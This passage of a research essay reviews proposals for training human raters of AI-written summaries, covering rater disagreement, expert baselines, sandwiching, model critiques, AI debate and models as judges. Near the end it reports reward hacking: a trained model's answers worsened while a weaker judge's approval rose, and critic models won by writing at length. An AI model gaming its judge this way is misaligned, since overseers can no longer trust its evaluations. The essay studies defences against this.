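Hagendorff and Fabi reject this distinction. They expect summarizing machines to have a "tremendous influence on our view of the world", so leaving some groups out of the summaries would be a serious problem even if the task seems simple. This reply is reasonable, because someone who reads only the summary of a news story can't tell what is missing from it.

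But it is hard to reconcile with their other proposals. Suppose an article about new bus routes mentions that the stop outside a clinic will close, and the summary leaves this out. The experts give the summary a 5. An older rater who depends on that stop gives it a 2, which counts as a failed quality check. If this happens often, the team discards that rater's data. Hiring a small group of skilled writers makes such a rater less likely to be included, and requiring the experts to agree pushes the team to choose experts with similar views.

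Hagendorff and Fabi would train experts to recognize their own biases, but they don't explain how a team should treat a well-founded minority view. One solution would be to apply the expert standard only to criteria with a checkable answer. The team would then correct a rater who overlooks an invented fact, but not one who cares about a different part of the article, because that rater may know something the experts don't.

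### When disagreement is informative

This solution depends on how much of the disagreement is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes errors, where a rater chooses an answer for an invalid reason, from real variation in how people understand or value something. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but teams should not try to eliminate the variation. Kraus and Kroll similarly separate tasks with an observable answer, such as counting words, from subjective tasks, which draw on people's experience and beliefs. They count judging what makes a good meeting summary as subjective, but warn that raters make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks too.

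*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of unreliable judgments in public preference datasets ranges from very little to nearly 50%, and warns that reward models memorize the errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports much better results from verified data collected under clear rules. Models trained on a mix of pairs that reflected opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial features such as text format. Keeping every judgment and treating them all alike can therefore make a reward model worse, even when each judgment is sincere.

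Research on individual disagreements suggests that most are not simple mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of chatbot responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Differences over how much detail to give played a part in 38% and 44% of cases in the two samples, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. The sorting also required judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately on it (kappa just under 0.6).

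These were chatbot responses, and raters can disagree about those because the request was unclear, which would not happen with a request for a summary. But Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, found that even the accuracy of a summary can be ambiguous. One summary in their study said that aliens had abducted a character, while the story mentioned only strange figures. Some readers accepted this as an obvious inference, and others called it unsupported.

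To test whether such wording causes disagreement, the team had a language model write clear and ambiguous versions of claims from story summaries. Three raters then judged whether each claim was faithful to the story. All three agreed on 56% of the clear claims and 27% of the ambiguous ones. Three people guessing between yes and no would all agree 25% of the time, so the raters agreed barely more often than chance on the ambiguous claims. Much of the disagreement on the clear claims was due to rater error. In a separate test, having a model rewrite the original claims to remove ambiguity raised agreement by 21 percentage points. Hagendorff and Fabi propose changes to the raters but don't consider rewriting the summaries.

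A team can identify the kind of disagreement it has by looking at where the variation in ratings comes from. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides this variation into differences between items, differences between raters, particular raters' reactions to particular items, and differences between occasions. If most of the variation comes from some items being harder for everyone, assuming a single right answer is defensible. In the paper's case study, much of it came from the raters and their reactions to particular items, which makes that assumption doubtful.

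*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose between two responses without having a real preference, and that researchers should consider this before deciding how to combine the answers. A simple check would be to show a rater the same comparison again a week later. In the bus example, an older rater who objects to the missing stop both times probably means it, while one who changes their answer may have been guessing.

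How a team combines raters' answers also affects whose views reach the model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that majority voting can underrepresent some social groups. The three-rater majority that worked well for Stiennon and colleagues has this drawback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested the effects of raters' demographics, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. According to *Hidden Consensus*, all three can change how the trained model behaves.

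Keeping the individual votes is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority choices and others on every vote. Both kinds predicted about as strong a preference for pairs of responses that had divided the raters as for pairs on which they agreed. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. This model distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better, by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Developers using such a model could keep the older rater's objection to the bus summary as evidence that readers differ, without deciding that either the rater or the experts were wrong.

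## Help for raters who cannot judge a summary alone

Early in their paper, Hagendorff and Fabi give the example of a model that condenses a computer science paper into two plain sentences. A rater with no scientific background finds the summary clear and scores it highly, but a researcher in the field finds it so oversimplified that it is false. Motivating the first rater better wouldn't fix this, because even a careful rater without the background would miss the problem.

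When raters cannot judge a summary alone, Hagendorff and Fabi turn to sandwiching, an idea from a 2021 post by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It involves a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. Researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who speak only one language might supervise a translation model, with bilingual people available to check the result. Cotra wanted to keep the experts' judgments out of the method being tested, because the exercise is practice for a time when models outperform everyone. In Hagendorff and Fabi's looser version, experts also supply the ratings used to train the raters, so some of the agreement would come from training that is unavailable on a task without experts.

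### Splitting long texts

If a text is very long, Hagendorff and Fabi would divide it among many raters, who would start with short paragraphs and work up to longer parts. Their example is Wu and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. Raters compared summaries of one piece at a time without having read the rest. Having them read whole books first would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

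To test the final summaries, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two raters read each one in full. On a seven-point scale, they gave a 6 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. Human-written summaries were still much better on average. The whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries of the parts because errors at each level carried over to the next.

The raters in training could not stop errors from passing from one summary to the next, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. If a chapter summary invents a death, a later summary that repeats it looks accurate. Splitting the book also removes context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only that passage might easily have accepted the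 mistake.

Splitting a text makes each part shorter but no less technical, so a layperson who can't follow a paper on cryptography probably can't follow one page of it either.

### Explaining terms and pointing out flaws

Hagendorff and Fabi take up Cotra's suggestion of training a model to explain technical terms to raters. This is easy to try, but they cite no test of it. The explanation could contain the same mistake as the summary, especially if similar models wrote both, and a rater who needs the explanation would have trouble noticing it.

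They also suggest using a model to point out flaws, an approach OpenAI had recently tested. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list everything wrong with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters who saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click, found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone.

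To check whether assisted raters were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the team had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and assisted raters found it 45% of the time. The people who had hidden the flaws judged a similar share of the raters' critiques valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. But assisted raters wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

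Hagendorff and Fabi object that this kind of help corrects ratings in only one direction, because the model points out faults but not merits. Ratings did fall with help, from an average of 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and raters found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% when working alone. But if raters tend to overlook flaws, their unaided ratings were too high. Saunders and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with an expert's, so we can't tell which average was more accurate.

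If critiques lowered every summary's score equally, training would not suffer, since comparisons and normalized scores would stay the same. An uneven drop would be a problem, and it could happen because the critique model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. A rater who accepts a quibble about a good summary might rank it below a bad one whose flaw the model missed. Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare summaries, which could have revealed such errors, but found that task harder to work with.

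Their raters also read stories, news and encyclopedia articles, so the critiques probably made up for limited attention more than for missing expertise.

### A debate about the summary

To balance criticism with praise, Hagendorff and Fabi propose that raters watch two models debate the value of a summary, one trained on human-written critiques and the other on human-written praise. The rater would then score the summary as usual.

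They adapt this from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the original, two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. Each model therefore benefits from exposing the other's false claims. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

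Hagendorff and Fabi keep the two sides of Irving's debate but don't mention a reward for winning. Their debaters would learn to write like critics and admirers, but this training wouldn't push either to correct the other's mistakes. The rater also has a different job from Irving's judge, who decides which of two answers is right. After hearing a summary praised and criticized, the rater still has to decide how much each point matters.

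The debate would need a second model and a new collection of praise written by people the team had carefully selected and trained. If each side had three turns of 100 words, reading the debate would nearly double the four minutes that Wu and colleagues estimate for a comparison. Hagendorff and Fabi concede that the debate may be excessive for summaries, and recommend it mainly as preparation for harder tasks.

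### Adding help in stages

Hagendorff and Fabi would add help only as needed. First, the experts refine the criteria and training until their agreement with one another reaches a set level. Then a few raters judge a small set of summaries. If their judgments don't match the experts', the team adds the model that explains terms, and if that isn't enough, the model that writes critiques. The team recruits the full group only once the small group agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with one another.

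Here is how this might go for comparisons between two summaries of a computer science paper. The numbers are invented:

| Who is compared | Agreement | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 80% | Accept the experts as the baseline |
| Raters without help, with experts | 62% | Explain technical terms |
| Raters with explanations, with experts | 69% | Add critiques |
| Raters with explanations and critiques, with experts | 79% | Recruit the full group |

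The procedure finds problems before the team has paid for thousands of ratings, but a small trial can mislead. With 50 comparisons per stage, each figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the rise from 62% to 69% could easily be chance. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 points. The team should also use new summaries at each stage, or raters may remember the earlier ones.

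Even if the 79% figure were reliable, it wouldn't show that the raters understood the papers. If the critique model had learned from the experts, raters could match them by adopting its critiques without thinking. Shared help can also make people agree by steering them toward the same view. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial with a single conference paper. The original reviewers had given it scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from an AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. A trial with one paper can't establish much, and the closer agreement doesn't show that the second group was more accurate. The study also warns that AI critiques may anchor reviewers' judgments.

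Planting errors, as Saunders and colleagues did, gives a better test because the right answer doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. But someone still has to know enough to plant a convincing error. Where no expert can judge, Hagendorff and Fabi's procedure can't begin because it has no baseline. Cotra hopes that a method that has worked for people at several levels of skill, and in several fields, will keep working when models become slightly better than the best experts. That is plausible, but agreement with experts can't confirm it.

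### Later experiments with human judges

Several later studies used questions with known answers that the judges were unlikely to know. They often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can question it. This comparison is relevant to Hagendorff and Fabi's worry about one-sided help, although a consultant may defend a correct answer, while a critic always looks for faults.

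In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When participants started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched about half the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views, but not statistically significant for skeptics.

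In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Consultancy again brought no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve, and it finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

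Pooling judges' individual answers helped more. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. This result fits Hagendorff and Fabi's caution about agreement reached through discussion, and suggests collecting raters' answers separately.

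A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found less support for debate. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, with separate groups receiving no help or one of nine forms of AI help. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quotations from web pages raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments side by side made no clear difference either way, possibly because raters ignored them.

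The debates in this study had only one turn, and raters could search the web themselves, which may explain the different result. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier studies says that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but that short debates without full access to the text did not help. Someone rating an ordinary news summary can check it against the article, so debate may add little. Debate is more promising when a layperson rates a summary of a technical paper, because they may not understand the paper well enough to check the summary against it. Jain and colleagues' results also suggest that a tool for explaining technical terms should quote reliable sources instead of giving its own verdict on the summary.

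Help can also stop being useful. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Hagendorff and Fabi would choose the type of help in a small trial and then use it throughout the project, but these results suggest repeating the trial as raters gain experience.

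### Models as judges

The closest test of a two-sided debate about summaries used no human judges. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had four copies of a Llama 3 model discuss whether a summary was faithful to its source. They assigned two copies the initial view that it was and two the view that it wasn't, but any copy could switch. On summaries of meetings, a single copy had a balanced accuracy of 68.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Discussion raised this to 69.1% without assigned views and 75.1% with them, so most of the gain came from assigning opposing views. The debaters missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

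Some of the debaters' apparent mistakes came from unclear summaries. Linguists marked 131 of 770 summary sentences as ambiguous, and when the team left these out, the debaters' balanced accuracy in that test rose from 79.7% to 87.5%.

A single critique may be enough, without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) tested model judges on code and logic problems and found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit, while further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. This result favors Hagendorff and Fabi's simpler proposal over their more elaborate one, although human raters may respond differently.

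Competition between the models may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. When the team added a critic and rewarded it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs, critics won almost every time by writing at length, and the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. A debate about summaries would need a similar safeguard, since raters can also favor longer texts.

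Models could also replace raters by scoring summaries themselves. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni had 24 models score 50 summaries of Italian news articles that an expert had also scored on five criteria. The models tended to score too high, especially for fluency and coherence. The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 with the expert on criteria such as relevance, but the highest correlation in its table of overall results is 0.277. One model's scores differed from the expert's by only about a point on average, yet their correlation was 0.03, which illustrates the weakness of Hagendorff and Fabi's agreement measure. The models are now old and a single expert set the standard, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

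People and models can also divide the work. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, more than the human raters did. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, about 15% of the total. Using the human raters' majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw search results and quotations. A team could divide summaries the same way, as long as the model's confidence reliably predicts when it is wrong.
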